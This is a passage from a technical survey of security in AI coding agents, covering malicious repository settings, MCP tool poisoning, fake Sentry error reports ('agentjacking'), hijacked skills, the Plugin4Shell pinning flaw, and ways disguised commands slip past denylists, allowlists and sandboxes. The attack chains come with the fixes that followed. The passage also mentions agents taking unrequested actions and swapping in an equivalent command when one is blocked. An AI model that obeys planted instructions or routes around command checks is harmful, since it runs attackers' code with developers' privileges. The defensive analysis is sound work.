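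Claude Code's older trust dialog warned that the project's MCP settings could run code, and it let the user trust the folder with the servers disabled. Version 2.1 replaced it with a general question about whether the user created or trusts the project. The new dialog also says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here", but an MCP server can reach any file the user can, including those outside the project. Claude Code shows stronger warnings for other settings. For example, if a project's settings would turn off permission prompts, a separate red warning appears with "No, exit" preselected.

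Anthropic treats a yes in the dialog as consent to the project's entire configuration. Adversa AI doesn't dispute where Anthropic sets the trust boundary, but argues that users can't give informed consent to something the dialog leaves out. The objection is fair, since a harness can at least name what it is about to start, as Gemini CLI does.

Build servers test and review code automatically, so no user is present to answer an approval dialog. Adversa AI found that Anthropic's official GitHub action enables a project's MCP servers without showing the dialog. An attacker's pull request could therefore start a program that reads the credentials available to that job.

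A more detailed dialog would still not reveal every attack. In *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, a demonstration from Mozilla's AI bug bounty program, 0DIN, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) asked Claude Code to get a newly cloned project running. The project's software would not start without a set-up step, which its error message named. Claude Code ran that step as a routine repair. The set-up script then looked up a value on the internet and executed it as a command, which gave the researchers remote control of the developer's account. The attack didn't need any hooks or MCP servers, so a dialog listing them would not have revealed it.

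Hall and Engelbrecht claim that every file in the repository would pass review. This seems too strong, because the script contained the step that fetched text and ran it, and an experienced reviewer might well have questioned that step. But even that reviewer could not have known what text the script would fetch later, because the attacker could change it without touching the repository. This is another case where what runs can differ from what was checked. The post demonstrates that the attack can work but doesn't report how often it succeeds against coding agents.

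The researchers want agents to show users what a set-up command will run, including any scripts it calls and anything those scripts download. The harness could do this fairly easily for scripts already on disk. If a script downloads something, the harness would have to intercept the text, show it to the user and make sure the script ran that same copy, because a second download might return something else.

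### Ignoring, asking or blocking writes

A harness can ignore dangerous settings from the project. Adversa AI proposes that Claude Code accept settings that approve MCP servers or tool calls only from outside the repository, such as from the user's own configuration or a company administrator's. The rule would also have to cover the project's local settings file, which is meant for one developer's preferences, because a repository can include one and Claude Code gives it priority over the shared project settings. Ignoring these settings would remove the shortcut behind CVE-2025-59536 regardless of when the dialog appeared. It would not protect build servers that use Anthropic's GitHub action unless the action also changed, because the action enables the project's servers even when no setting approves them. Under this rule, each developer would have to approve the team's tools once on their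 own machine.

A list of dangerous environment variables for a harness to ignore will always be incomplete, because any program can give its own meaning to a variable. Datadog Security Labs used a project's environment variables to make Claude Code run a program from the repository in place of Git. Claude Code calls Git at launch, so the substitute ran after the user trusted the folder but before the first prompt. A harness would do better to accept only the few project settings known to be harmless.

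Asking the user about each setting keeps more of the convenience. Codex does this for hooks. It stores a fingerprint, or hash, of each hook's definition and skips any hook whose current definition the user hasn't reviewed. But the fingerprint covers only the definition, so someone can change a script that the hook calls without triggering another review. Datadog Security Labs also found that once the user had trusted a project's folder, Codex started the project's local MCP servers without a second review. Mindgard would extend the fingerprint to all settings that can run code and to the scripts they call, and show the user what changed and who changed it.

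OpenAI objected that asking again would cause approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. Mindgard replies that these files rarely change once a project is set up. That is plausible for a team working in the same few repositories, but less so for someone who opens several unfamiliar ones a day.

Preventing the agent from changing settings would have stopped its edits in CurXecute and the Copilot attack, but it doesn't protect against settings that arrive with the repository. The protection has to cover new files as well as existing ones, and every format that any component reads, including those borrowed from other products. This restriction also prevents the agent from setting up a hook the user wants, unless the harness lets the user approve that particular change.

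Cohen prefers to run hooks under the same sandbox and approval rules as the agent's other commands. An agent would then gain no extra power by writing a hook, and a hook supplied by a repository would face the same limits. Some useful hooks may need access that the sandbox denies, though, and the user would have to approve those separately.

Ignoring the settings is the best default for an unfamiliar repository, because the user knows too little to judge each one. Asking the user makes more sense in a project they already work on, where a changed setting is unusual enough to deserve attention. Write protection is useful in both cases. None of these measures would have stopped 0DIN's attack, which reached the machine through an ordinary set-up command. Datadog Security Labs therefore advises developers to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment with no sensitive credentials.

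## Tools, skills and plugins from third parties

Developers choose the extensions they install, unlike the settings that arrive with a repository. But an extension keeps supplying text to the model and code to the machine long after that choice, and its author, or whoever takes over from the author, can change both.

### How an MCP server connects

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 so that tool makers would not have to write a separate connection for every harness. *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) describes how the protocol works. The harness first connects to each server and requests a list of its tools. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which states what parameters the tool accepts. The harness puts this list in the context, so the model receives it before the user's request. When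 the model calls a tool, the harness passes the call and its parameters to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result as text.

Suppose the developer with the failing test also connects a server for an error-tracking service and asks the agent what crashed overnight. By the time the agent answers, the harness has relied on the server's identity (that the program or web address really belongs to the named service), its description of its tools, its code, and the data it returned. A server can be trustworthy in some of these respects but not others. For example, a genuine, well-written server can return false data that someone else deliberately submitted.

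The protocol also changes how far the effects of an ordinary mistake can spread. In a conventional application, programmers decide in advance which function calls which, but with the protocol, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the model decides while it works and can feed the output of one server's tool into another's. A server's author therefore can't know what will arrive as a parameter or who influenced it.

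### Instructions in a tool's description

The model is supposed to act on a tool's description, which explains when and how to use the tool. An attacker can add malicious instructions to that description. For example, a server could offer a date conversion tool whose description also says that the model must read a certain private file before each conversion and pass the contents along in an extra parameter. The tool would still give the user the right date while sending the file's contents to the server's author.

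Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Invariant Labs published a demonstration in April 2025, five months after Anthropic introduced the protocol, according to rawveg's *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised*. A poisoned tool can do harm even if the model never calls it, because its description is in the context with those of every other server's tools and can include instructions for using those tools too. For example, a server with no access to the user's email can try to influence how the agent sends email. Skill descriptions, which several harnesses place in the system role, can be abused in the same way.

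Tool poisoning is easier to catch than planted text in a web page, because the tool's description arrives at a known moment, before the model has used it. A harness could ask the user to approve the full description at installation, store a fingerprint of it, and ask again if the server later sends a different description, much as Codex does with hooks. Users might not notice a bad description, though. Kumar and colleagues cite one study in which many users struggled to recognize malicious servers, and another in which researchers built such servers and found them cheap to make and hard to detect.

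### Ordinary bugs in servers and clients

A server written in good faith can still contain bugs, and an attacker who can reach the server directly may be able to exploit them without involving a model. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collected the known cases by searching the CVE database, the public register of software flaws, for records from January 2025 to February 2026. The search returned 119 records, most of them unrelated to AI because "MCP" is also an abbreviation in chip packaging, industrial control and healthcare. After the researchers removed the unrelated records, duplicates, and incomplete or unconfirmed entries, 24 remained.

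Of the 24 flaws, 14 are critical, seven high, two medium and one low. Eleven are in servers, eight in clients (the programs that connect to servers) and five in the development kits that programmers use to build both. Seven are command injection, in which a value meant as data becomes part of a command. Five are path traversal, in which a file path leads outside the folder it was meant to stay in, and four let an attacker run code in other ways. The remaining eight include missing access checks and a password-like secret written into the program.

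Anthropic's server for Git, the version-control program, accounts for three of the critical cases. In one, the server passed values from a tool call to Git's command line without cleaning them. Anyone who could influence those values, for example by planting text that the model read, could run commands with the server's privileges. In another, the server did not properly check whether a requested path lay inside the single repository to which a user had restricted it. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2025.12.17. Approving the server by name would not have revealed them, because the server did come from Anthropic.

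Flaws in clients and development kits more often concern who may connect to what. A weakness in the TypeScript development kit allowed a malicious web page to reach an MCP server running on the visitor's own machine. In Dive, an MCP client, a link could install a server without adequate confirmation from the user. He, Patel and Wang trace three of the 24 cases partly to the protocol, whose first version defined the format of messages but left several security requirements unspecified. The main cause, found in 18 cases, was that the software failed to check its input.

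These proportions describe only the flaws that somebody found and registered, and people are more likely to register a serious flaw than a trivial one. So 21 of 24 being high or critical doesn't mean that most bugs in MCP software are that serious. The dates are also of little use, because 14 records are assigned to January 2025, many because the source gave only a year.

Kumar and colleagues looked for weaknesses nobody had reported. They ran automated analyzers over 222 open-source MCP servers written in Python, with a language model helping to check the findings, and found at least one weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. The analyzers scan code without running it and flag patterns that often lead to trouble, such as a parameter that flows into a system command, but a match doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the code. The true number of exploitable flaws is very uncertain, because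 the register surely misses many and the analyzers probably flag some harmless code. Still, the register alone includes critical bugs in a server from the company that designed the protocol.

### Honest servers that carry a stranger's text

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from applications. Many come from website visitors' browsers, so Sentry gives each project a key that developers can safely publish in the site's code. Anyone with the key can send reports but not read them. This design was reasonable when only people read the reports, since they would be puzzled by a strange one and move on.

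Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack on coding agents that read error reports from Sentry. The attacker sends Sentry a false error report containing a command, presented as Sentry's own advice for resolving the error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the open errors, the agent retrieves the false report along with the real ones through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's full privileges. Tenet, a company that specializes in securing agents, calls the attack "agentjacking".

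The attack worked because the agent trusted the report as much as it trusted Sentry, the service that delivered it. Every component was genuine, and none had the kind of bug usually listed in the CVE database. The server was Sentry's own, its description was accurate, and it correctly returned what Sentry had received. Firewalls and similar products did not stop the attack, because the developer's tools were allowed to perform each step.

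*New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded 85% of the time against popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The agents ran the code even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Accounts of the scale differ slightly. Tenet reports that more than 100 agents acted on false errors in controlled testing, while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that assistants at more than 100 companies ran the test code. Tenet also found 2,388 organizations with a valid public key exposed. Their Sentry projects would accept a false report, but some of these organizations may never have connected an agent to Sentry.

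The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Tenet informed Sentry of the problem on June 3, 2026. Sentry acknowledged it, called it "technically not defensible" and added a filter that blocks one particular string. An attacker can presumably use a different string. Sentry is partly right, though, because it can't verify the sender of every report without giving up the openness its product depends on. But it could change how its MCP server presents a report. If the server returned Sentry's advice and the sender's text in separate fields, the harness's software could tell the attacker's command from Sentry's own guidance. A model might still follow the command, because models are poor at tracking where text came from.

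The same problem exists wherever strangers can write and agents can read. The Next Web mentions support tickets, GitHub issues and documentation. By August, Tenet had a related technique that also relied on fake reports, and it estimated that half of the Fortune 500 were vulnerable, according to *"Ghostjacking" Exploits AI Agents' Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026). Every service that accepts text from strangers would need its own fix, which is a strong argument for fixing the problem in the harness instead.

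### Malicious skills and hijacked repositories

The author of a malicious skill or plugin that includes a script needs only to get people to install it.

The security company AIR tested how hard that is. It put a malicious skill in a marketplace, and the skill spread until AIR could have controlled more than 26,000 agents, according to *Plugin4Shell*, a September 2026 report that also summarizes the company's earlier work. AIR's second study, SkillJacking, covered skills that were harmless when people installed them. An attacker could replace their contents by taking over the repositories behind them. AIR counts 925 hijacked skills, affecting 134,000 agents.

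AIR sells a marketplace and a filter for extensions, so it benefits if public extensions look dangerous. Its figures show how many agents an attacker can reach, which depends heavily on a few popular skills. They don't show what share of the skills in a marketplace such as ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, are malicious. To measure that share, auditors have to decide what counts as malicious. A scanner that flags every skill able to run commands will flag many harmless ones, since running commands is often the purpose of the skill. A scanner that looks for known malicious code will miss a skill that downloads its instructions later. Two audits of the same marketplace could therefore report very different rates and both be accurate by their own definitions.

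The hijacked repositories are harder for users to guard against, because someone who had read every line of one of those skills before installing it would have found nothing wrong.

### Version pinning and Plugin4Shell

The standard protection against later changes is to pin a version. A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalog. Each entry gives the address of a plugin's repository and can also name one commit, a saved version of the files. Git identifies each commit by a hash, a string of 40 characters calculated from the contents, so in practice nobody can change the files and keep the same hash. A reviewer approves one commit and the catalog records its hash, so the owner's later changes to the repository should not reach the user.

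Pinning is optional. Red Hat (2026), in a guide to securing plugins for Claude Code, warns that without it, a user who runs the installer again gets whatever is on the repository's main branch at that moment, so one malicious commit reaches everyone who installs afterward. Red Hat gives the same warning about automated build jobs that refer to an outside component by branch instead of by commit. Those jobs often hold credentials that can change the project's code.

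In September 2026, AIR showed that pinning had not worked as promised in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot or Gemini CLI. Each harness requested the pinned commit from Git without checking that the code it ended up with came from that commit. Git accepts several kinds of names in the same place, and a repository's owner can choose some of them. By creating an ambiguous name, the owner could make Git supply different code while the harness reported a clean installation of the pinned version. Gemini CLI failed in a slightly different way, as it fetched the correct commit but lost it in the next step. The flaw, which AIR named Plugin4Shell, resembles the error in Cursor that let a contributor change an MCP server after colleagues had approved it. In both cases, the software checked a name and ran whatever the name pointed to.

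An attacker had to control the plugin's repository to exploit the flaw, either as a dishonest author, through a stolen account or after a change of ownership. AIR's count of 925 hijacked skills suggests that such control is not hard to get. The victim only needed to have the plugin installed.

According to Constantin's *Plugin4Shell* (2026), the fix only requires the harness to check which commit it received and stop if that differs from the pin. AIR found the flaw in May and told all four vendors in June. The table combines AIR's timeline with Digital Matters' checks against the vendors' own pages (*Plugin4Shell*, 2026).

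| Harness | Fixed version | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179 | Released June 16; Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on June 17 |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | AIR verified the fix on August 12 |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported by late September | GitHub's documentation described pinned plugins as immune to later branch changes |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on August 4 that it was retiring the product |

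OpenAI's list of changes mentions the new check, but Anthropic's notes for version 2.1.179 don't. Digital Matters reports that, as of September 18, the flaw had no CVE number and none of the vendors had published an advisory. A company that relies on release notes and CVE records to decide what to update would have had no warning from Anthropic that this update was important.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with its own earlier study of hijacked skills. AIR's claim that marketplaces can't fully solve the problem is better supported, because the harness interprets the pin on the user's machine, after the marketplace's role has ended. A marketplace could refuse repositories from any host that permits the ambiguous names, but in practice this would leave only GitHub, exclude hosts that the harnesses officially support,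 and not help Gemini CLI.

### What each defense covers

Signing, review, pinning and limited permissions protect against different failures, though they are sometimes recommended together as if they all protected against the same one.

| Defense | Instructions in a description | Bugs in a server | A stranger's text from an honest server | A package that changes after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
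| Signing | No | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker can sign too |
| Review | Yes, if someone reads the description | Some | No | Only if repeated for every version |
| Pinning with verification | Only against later changes | No, and it can delay fixes | No | Yes, for the files it covers |
| Separate permissions for each extension | Very little | Limits the damage | Very little | Limits the damage done by code |

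A signature shows that the holder of a particular key published exactly these files. It would stop an attacker who took over the repository but not the key, but it doesn't protect against an author who turns dishonest or show that the code is good. skills.sh's *Agent Supply Chain Integrity* says that agent plugins and MCP servers lack the systems ordinary software packages have for proving origin. It offers a partial substitute, a skill that records a hash of every file in a plugin and later checks the files against those hashes. This detects tampering only if the user keeps the hashes somewhere the attacker can't change them, because an attacker who can replace both the files and the hashes can make them match.

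Review is the only one of the four that can catch a malicious description before the model reads it. Reviewing a skill is harder than reviewing ordinary code because the dangerous part may be a harmless-looking English sentence. A review also goes out of date with the next version, so it has limited value unless the harness pins the reviewed version and verifies the pin.

But pinning also keeps old bugs in place. A developer who pinned Anthropic's Git server in the autumn of 2025 would have kept its critical bugs after Anthropic fixed them. Somebody has to review each update and move the pin, quickly when the update fixes a security flaw and cautiously when it might introduce one, and it is often hard to tell which. A pin also doesn't cover anything a plugin downloads while it runs. With a remote MCP server, a developer can pin only the list of tools, because the code is on somebody else's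 computer.

Giving each extension its own permissions would change more. Red Hat says that Claude Code plugins run without a sandbox and inherit everything the user can do. Trust also passes down a chain when a skill calls a command, the command calls a script, and the script contacts an MCP server. The harness could instead give each extension only the access its job requires. The date converter would get no access to files or the network, and the Git server would get access to one repository. The path traversal bug would then have exposed nothing outside that repository, whoever had written the check, and a hijacked plugin could damage only what the original plugin had been allowed to access. The limits would have to cover more than files, since a plugin can include a hook that answers permission prompts and a server may hold tokens for an outside account. Extension authors would have to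 declare what access they need, and users would have to judge whether each request was reasonable. An update that newly asks for network access would at least give users a reason to look closely.

Limiting an extension's permissions helps much less when the attack is in text the agent reads. In agentjacking, Sentry's server needed permission only to contact Sentry, and it never exceeded that. The agent ran the attacker's command through its own shell tool, with the developer's privileges. A poisoned description similarly gets the agent to misuse tools that belong to the harness or to other servers. The harness therefore has to check the command the agent proposes, even when the data that prompted it came from a reputable service.

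## From model output to executed command

In agentjacking, as in many other attacks on agents, the damage came from a command that the harness ran. Harnesses often check a command before running it, but most of these checks examine only its text, which the checker can interpret differently from the software that executes it.

### From tool call to running program

A tool call usually reaches the harness as structured data containing the tool's name and a set of named arguments. The harness parses this data and checks the arguments against the tool's schema. Cline failed at this step when it mistook a quotation for a request. Even correct parsing confirms only that an argument has the right form. *Permissions and sandboxing*, a UT Austin slide deck, gives the example of a file path inside the permitted folder that links to payroll data elsewhere. The schema accepts the path because it is a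 valid string. The harness has to follow the link to tell whether the file is inside the folder.

For a shell tool, the main argument is a whole command written as one string. The harness checks the string and passes it to a shell such as Bash, which rewrites it before running anything. The shell replaces variables with their values, runs any nested commands and inserts their output, replaces wildcards with the names of matching files, and removes quotation marks. It then starts a program and gives it the resulting list of arguments. Consider this harmless command:

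`echo "Report for $day"`

If an earlier command set `day` to Monday, the command `echo "Report for $day"` prints "Report for Monday". A filter searching the command for the word "Monday" would not find it, because the shell adds the word after the filter has finished. To predict the result, the filter would have to apply the shell's rules exactly and know what each variable contains when the command runs.

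The program then interprets its arguments in its own way. Some arguments are options that change what it does, and many programs also read environment variables and settings files. A checker can therefore predict the argument list correctly and still be wrong about what the program will do.

MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex checked commands for PowerShell, Microsoft's shell. PowerShell has a marker that tells it to stop interpreting the rest of a line in the usual way. Codex's checker interpreted this one marker differently from PowerShell and so classified some commands that write files as safe. A malicious repository could use such a command to change Codex's configuration without the user's approval, and Codex might later start a program named in that configuration. OpenAI fixed the flaw in version 0.131.0. The sandbox stayed on despite the error, and by default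 it could still block the write on macOS and Linux.

### Denylists

A denylist blocks commands that match certain patterns and leaves the rest to other rules. It works only if its author can list every command that has the unwanted effect. In *One Goal, Many Commands*, Chen and Lin (2026) tested whether this held for 1,709 denylists from GitHub, written for Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, an open-source agent. One was meant to protect files containing secrets by blocking six commands that print text, but it left out a common program for comparing two files, which can also print their contents.

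Chen and Lin define an operation *o* by its effect on the file system, which it takes from state *s* to state *s*′ = *o*(*s*). Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the same result, however different they look. A denylist targets an operation if it blocks at least one command that performs it, and it is fragile if it misses another:

fragility(*o*) = (lists that target *o* but miss a command that performs it) / (all lists that target *o*)

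The researchers built a tool called ShellSieve to find the missed commands. A language model reads the documentation of each program on a standard Debian Linux system and suggests ways to perform an operation. ShellSieve runs each suggestion in a sandbox on a marked file and checks whether the operation worked. If it didn't, the model gets the error message and up to five chances to correct the command.

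Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on which of seven file operations they targeted, such as reading, deleting or changing permissions. Most lists came from obscure projects, but even among the 11 projects with at least 1,000 stars, the rate stayed above 44% for every operation. A list meant to block reading would need 217 more commands on average to be complete. Less popular commands were more likely to be missed, probably because the people who wrote the lists did not know them. Still, few of the missed commands were obscure tricks, and many had the relevant use described on a public page of common examples.

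Chen and Lin also suggest that the people who write the lists deliberately leave out programs with several uses, because the agent needs them for legitimate work. Programs that could perform more than one of the seven operations got past a median of 664 lists, compared with 281 for programs that could perform only one. This is weak evidence of intent, since a program with more uses has more chances to get past a list.

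The fragility rates probably understate what an attacker could do. ShellSieve confirmed every bypass by running it, but it can't have found them all, and it did not test network operations. But a fragile list may still do what its author wanted. The instructor behind the UT Austin slides lets Claude Code run every shell command without asking, except for about 20 "accident guardrails". That list is almost certainly fragile by Chen and Lin's definition, but the instructor knows it can't stop everything and relies on backups and on reviewing changes. A command the list misses also doesn't necessarily run, because another rule may still send it to the user or an automatic reviewer.

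Vendors' own lists have gaps too. In automatic mode, Claude Code has a built-in list of shells and language interpreters that must go to the classifier even if the user's rules allow them. Chen and Lin found that the list omitted a standard text-processing program that can start a shell, and reported this to Anthropic.

### Allowlists by command name

An allowlist names the commands that may run without approval, so leaving out a harmless command only triggers an extra prompt. Leaving a dangerous command off a denylist can let an attack through. Adversa AI's *GuardFall*, a June 2026 survey of open-source agents, tested an optional filter in Cline against 13 disguised commands. Eight passed when the filter used only a denylist, and two passed when it also used an allowlist.

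The simplest allowlists check only the command's name, which works only if the name determines what the command does. Codex allowlisted five Git subcommands this way, including one that displays a saved change, and ran them without approval and outside the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) showed that the display command can also write text chosen by the caller to a file. Instructions planted in a project's documentation could lead Codex to rewrite the repository's Git settings to name the attacker's program. Git would then run that program the next time the developer compared two versions of the code.

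Fogel reported the flaw on January 7, 2026. The staff who first reviewed the report for OpenAI could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel replied that a model may refuse nine times and comply on the tenth, and that nothing in Codex would then stop the command. OpenAI rated the severity 8.6 out of 10 and released a fix in version 0.95.0 on February 4.

According to Mend.io's *WS-2026-0013* (2026), the fixed version checks Git's arguments and any settings supplied with the command, and asks for approval unless the command only reads data. This is much better than trusting the command's name, but Git has many options and the vendor must understand each one. In April, Codex version 0.128.0 stopped automatically approving another form of Git command, one that selects a different directory, according to Backslash Security. Fogel also suggests asking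 for approval of every Git command, which would be safer but would constantly interrupt developers.

Cursor's allowlist failed because an attacker could change what an approved command would do before it ran. Cursor decided whether a command needed approval by looking for the programs it would run. Lisichkin (2026), in *The Agent Security Paradox*, found that Cursor ran several commands that are built into the shell, rather than being separate programs, without asking, even when the allowlist was empty. These commands could change environment variables, including one that tells Git which program displays its output. Planted text could lead the agent to change that variable silently. When the developer then approved an ordinary Git command, Git would start the attacker's program. Other variants used unusual shell syntax to write files or run code without any approval.

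The flaw, CVE-2026-22708, shows why the user's judgment doesn't necessarily help. Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* points out that the prompt was accurate and the command was harmless on its own. Lisichkin reported the flaw in August 2025, and Cursor released a fix in January 2026, in version 2.3 according to NVD's *CVE-2026-22708*. Cursor now asks about any command it can't classify and describes its allowlist as "best-effort".

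Lisichkin proposes abandoning allowlists and letting agents run anything inside an isolated environment. Allowlists make this attack easier because they can let the final command run without the developer's approval. But without an allowlist, the developer would only see a prompt for a command that looks harmless, so the protection would have to come from the isolation.

### Allowlists by parsed arguments

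A more careful allowlist examines the whole command. OpenAI's *Rules*, the documentation for Codex's permission rules, describes one that compares a command's arguments with an approved sequence. For instance, a rule can allow the GitHub command that displays a pull request without allowing the one that merges it. If a script is a simple chain of commands, Codex splits it, judges each command separately and applies the strictest result. If the script contains variables, wildcards, nested commands or redirected output, Codex treats the whole script as a single call to the shell without trying to interpret it, so a rule that allows one of the commands inside doesn't approve the script.

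Claude Code tries to parse more of the shell's language. It removes certain wrappers, such as a command that sets a time limit, and checks the command inside. If a command begins by setting an environment variable, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is known to be safe. Claude Code also asks for approval when a wildcard appears with a program that has dangerous options, because the shell could replace the wildcard with a file name that the program reads as one of those options. Anthropic warns that rules meant to restrict a command's arguments are still "fragile". For example, a rule allowing downloads from one website doesn't stop the site from redirecting the request elsewhere.

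This kind of check depends on its parser reading commands the same way the shell does, and on the vendor knowing which options make each program dangerous. The PowerShell flaw was a failure of the first condition, and the repeated repairs to Codex's Git rules show how hard the second is to meet. When either is uncertain, the checker can ask the user.

GuardFall gives the clearest comparison of the approaches. Adversa AI examined 11 open-source agents, extracted the command filters from those that had one, and tested the filters with five kinds of disguised command. Some hid a word with quotation marks or a variable, or produced it with a nested command. Others decoded text and passed it to a shell, or used an ordinary program's destructive options. The researchers then ran live attacks in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 read planted text. They checked whether each attack had changed a marker file.

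| Agents | Protection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes, opencode, Goose | Patterns matched against the raw text | All 16 test commands passed in opencode and 22 of 23 in Goose; all five kinds worked against Hermes |
| Cline (optional filter), Roo Code | Patterns matched after splitting the command into words | 2 of 13 passed in Cline and 4 of 18 in Roo Code |
| Aider, Plandex, Open Interpreter | No filter by default; the user approves commands | No automatic check if the user turns on automatic execution |
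| OpenHands, SWE-agent | A disposable container | Commands reached the host only in local mode, which turns the container off |
| Continue | Five-step evaluation | None of 21 passed without approval |

Adversa AI counts the first ten agents as exploitable, but only five of them had a filter to bypass. The others had different weaknesses, and the containers worked as long as users left them on. The live attacks also required the model to produce the harmful command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably refused a direct request to run a destructive command, but it produced the same command when a build file or a tool's documentation presented it as routine work.

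Continue did best because each step of its evaluation handles a different source of disagreement with the shell:

1. It splits the command into words as the shell would, which undoes tricks with quotation marks.
2. If the command contains a variable, it asks the user.
3. It evaluates nested commands separately and never treats the whole more leniently than its parts.
4. It asks before passing text to a shell or a language interpreter.
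5. It blocks a fixed list of destructive commands, whatever the user's settings.

Steps 2 and 4 work without predicting what the shell will do, because the evaluator prompts the user when it can't determine the result. This makes Continue inconvenient, since it prompts for many everyday commands, including any that refer to the home directory through a variable. Its command-line version has an automatic mode that runs these commands without asking. In that mode, 18 of 24 attack commands ran or would have run, while the fixed list still blocked the other six. In the default mode, Continue blocked or asked about all 24.

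Adversa AI calls Continue's evaluator "sound", which is too strong, because it also reports that some nested commands inside quotation marks remain a problem, as do many ordinary programs with destructive options. Continue's result of zero out of 21 shows that it handled the tested commands much better than its competitors, but a determined attacker would look for commands that weren't tested.

### Checks on effects

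A harness could judge a command by what it does, so disguising the command's text would not help an attacker. It could run the command on a disposable copy of the project and show the user which files changed, or save the original files to undo the changes later. Rashidi describes YoloFS, a proposed file system that stages an agent's changes and can reverse them.

The approach assumes that the harness can see every important effect in time to prevent or undo it. Undoing file changes doesn't recall a message the command has already sent over the network. A trial run can also mislead, since the command may behave differently the next time if the date has changed or it downloads a new version of a file.

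Some effects also look harmless when they happen. The Codex attack first made a small change to a settings file, and the attacker's program ran only when the developer later used Git. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) therefore argue in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that a policy should consider the exact command, its directory, the settings it will use and its possible side effects. Such a policy would be ideal, but it requires detailed knowledge of every program the agent might run.

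### Tools that bypass the check

Google's code editor, Antigravity, has a built-in tool that searches for files by name. The tool passed the agent's search pattern, unchecked, to a helper program. If the pattern began with a hyphen, the helper read it as an option, and one of its options runs a program on every file found. Planted text could lead the agent to create a file containing the attacker's commands and then use the search tool to run them. Lisichkin (2026), in *Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity*, confirmed that the attack worked in Secure Mode, Antigravity's strictest setting, with automatic execution turned off.

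Secure Mode restricts network access, prevents writes outside the project and runs commands in a sandbox. But it applied these limits only to shell commands, and Antigravity classified file search as a built-in tool. The search ran before Secure Mode evaluated anything. Lisichkin reported the flaw on January 7, 2026, and Google marked it as fixed on February 28.

Programmers can prevent this mistake by checking the pattern and inserting a standard separator to mark the end of the helper's options, but that fixes only one tool. Antigravity's "built-in" label indicated who had written the tool but not what other programs it could start. Gemini CLI's memory tool, which could write outside the sandbox, had a similar exemption.

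Every tool call should therefore pass through the same check, at a point the harness can't skip. The check can apply different rules to different tools, since a file search normally needs less scrutiny than a shell command. But if a search tool is about to start another program, the harness should examine the program and its final arguments as it would if they had come through the shell. Otherwise, an attacker can look for the tool that runs the same program with the weakest checks.

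### Accidents and attacks

Command checks work much better against accidents, because an agent that makes an honest mistake has no reason to disguise the command. A rule against force-pushing to a shared branch will usually catch an agent that misunderstands its task and proposes the command in its normal form. Rashidi cites a study in which agents took harmless but unrequested actions at rates of up to 17.1%, and a rule can stop such actions if the user knows in advance which ones are unwelcome. An allowlist also spares the developer from approving the same harmless command dozens of times a day.

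Even for preventing accidents, a deny rule covers only the forms of a command that its author thought of. If the harness blocks one command, an agent trying to finish its task may choose another with the same effect. Anthropic's documentation says a deny rule covers the form Claude usually produces and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

Checking a command's text also can't catch harmful code stored elsewhere. In one of GuardFall's live attacks, a contributor's pull request changed a project's build file so that running the tests first deleted the developer's cloud credentials. Plandex read the build file and proposed the usual command for running the tests. Even a perfect parser would have found nothing wrong with that command, and blocking test runs would make a coding agent much less useful. If the operating system had denied the agent's processes access to the credentials,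 the deletion would have failed whichever command had started it. Anthropic tells users to turn on the sandbox for file and network limits that must hold regardless of the command's text.

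## Approval prompts, automatic reviewers and saved permission rules

Checks on a command's text settle the clear cases. The rest go to the user, a second model, or a program the user has assigned to decide them. The decision may apply to a single call, or the harness may save it as a rule for all similar calls in the future.

### Allow, ask and deny

A permission rule in Claude Code can allow a matching tool call, deny it or make Claude Code ask the user first. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a user denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files, Claude Code still blocks that command. To allow it, the user has to replace the deny rule with a narrower one.

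The same order applies across settings files, so a deny rule in one file overrides an allow rule in any other. Rules can come from the user's settings, the project's settings, or managed settings, which a company's administrator controls. A project's allow rules take effect only after the user has trusted the folder, but its ask and deny rules apply immediately because they can only restrict the agent.

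Other harnesses use a different order. Docker's agent puts allow rules ahead of ask rules, according to its *Permissions* documentation. If one rule allows a tool and another requires approval for each use, Claude Code shows a prompt, while Docker's agent runs the tool without one. Someone who copies rules from Claude Code to Docker's agent could lose a prompt without noticing.

When no rule matches a call, the permission mode determines what happens. In Claude Code's Manual mode, which prompts the user before most actions, the user can approve the call once, approve it and skip the prompt for similar calls, or refuse it. Skipping future prompts for a shell command saves an allow rule that applies to every later session in that repository, while for a file edit the approval lasts only until the session ends.

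### How one approval enlarges what an agent may do

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Abuse*, describe the actions that need no approval as a set. Let *S* be the actions the sandbox permits, *P* the saved allow rules *π*₁ to *π*ₙ, and ⟦*π*⟧ all the actions that match a rule *π*. Then:

*A*(*P*) = *S* ∪ ⟦*π*₁⟧ ∪ ⟦*π*₂⟧ ∪ … ∪ ⟦*π*ₙ⟧

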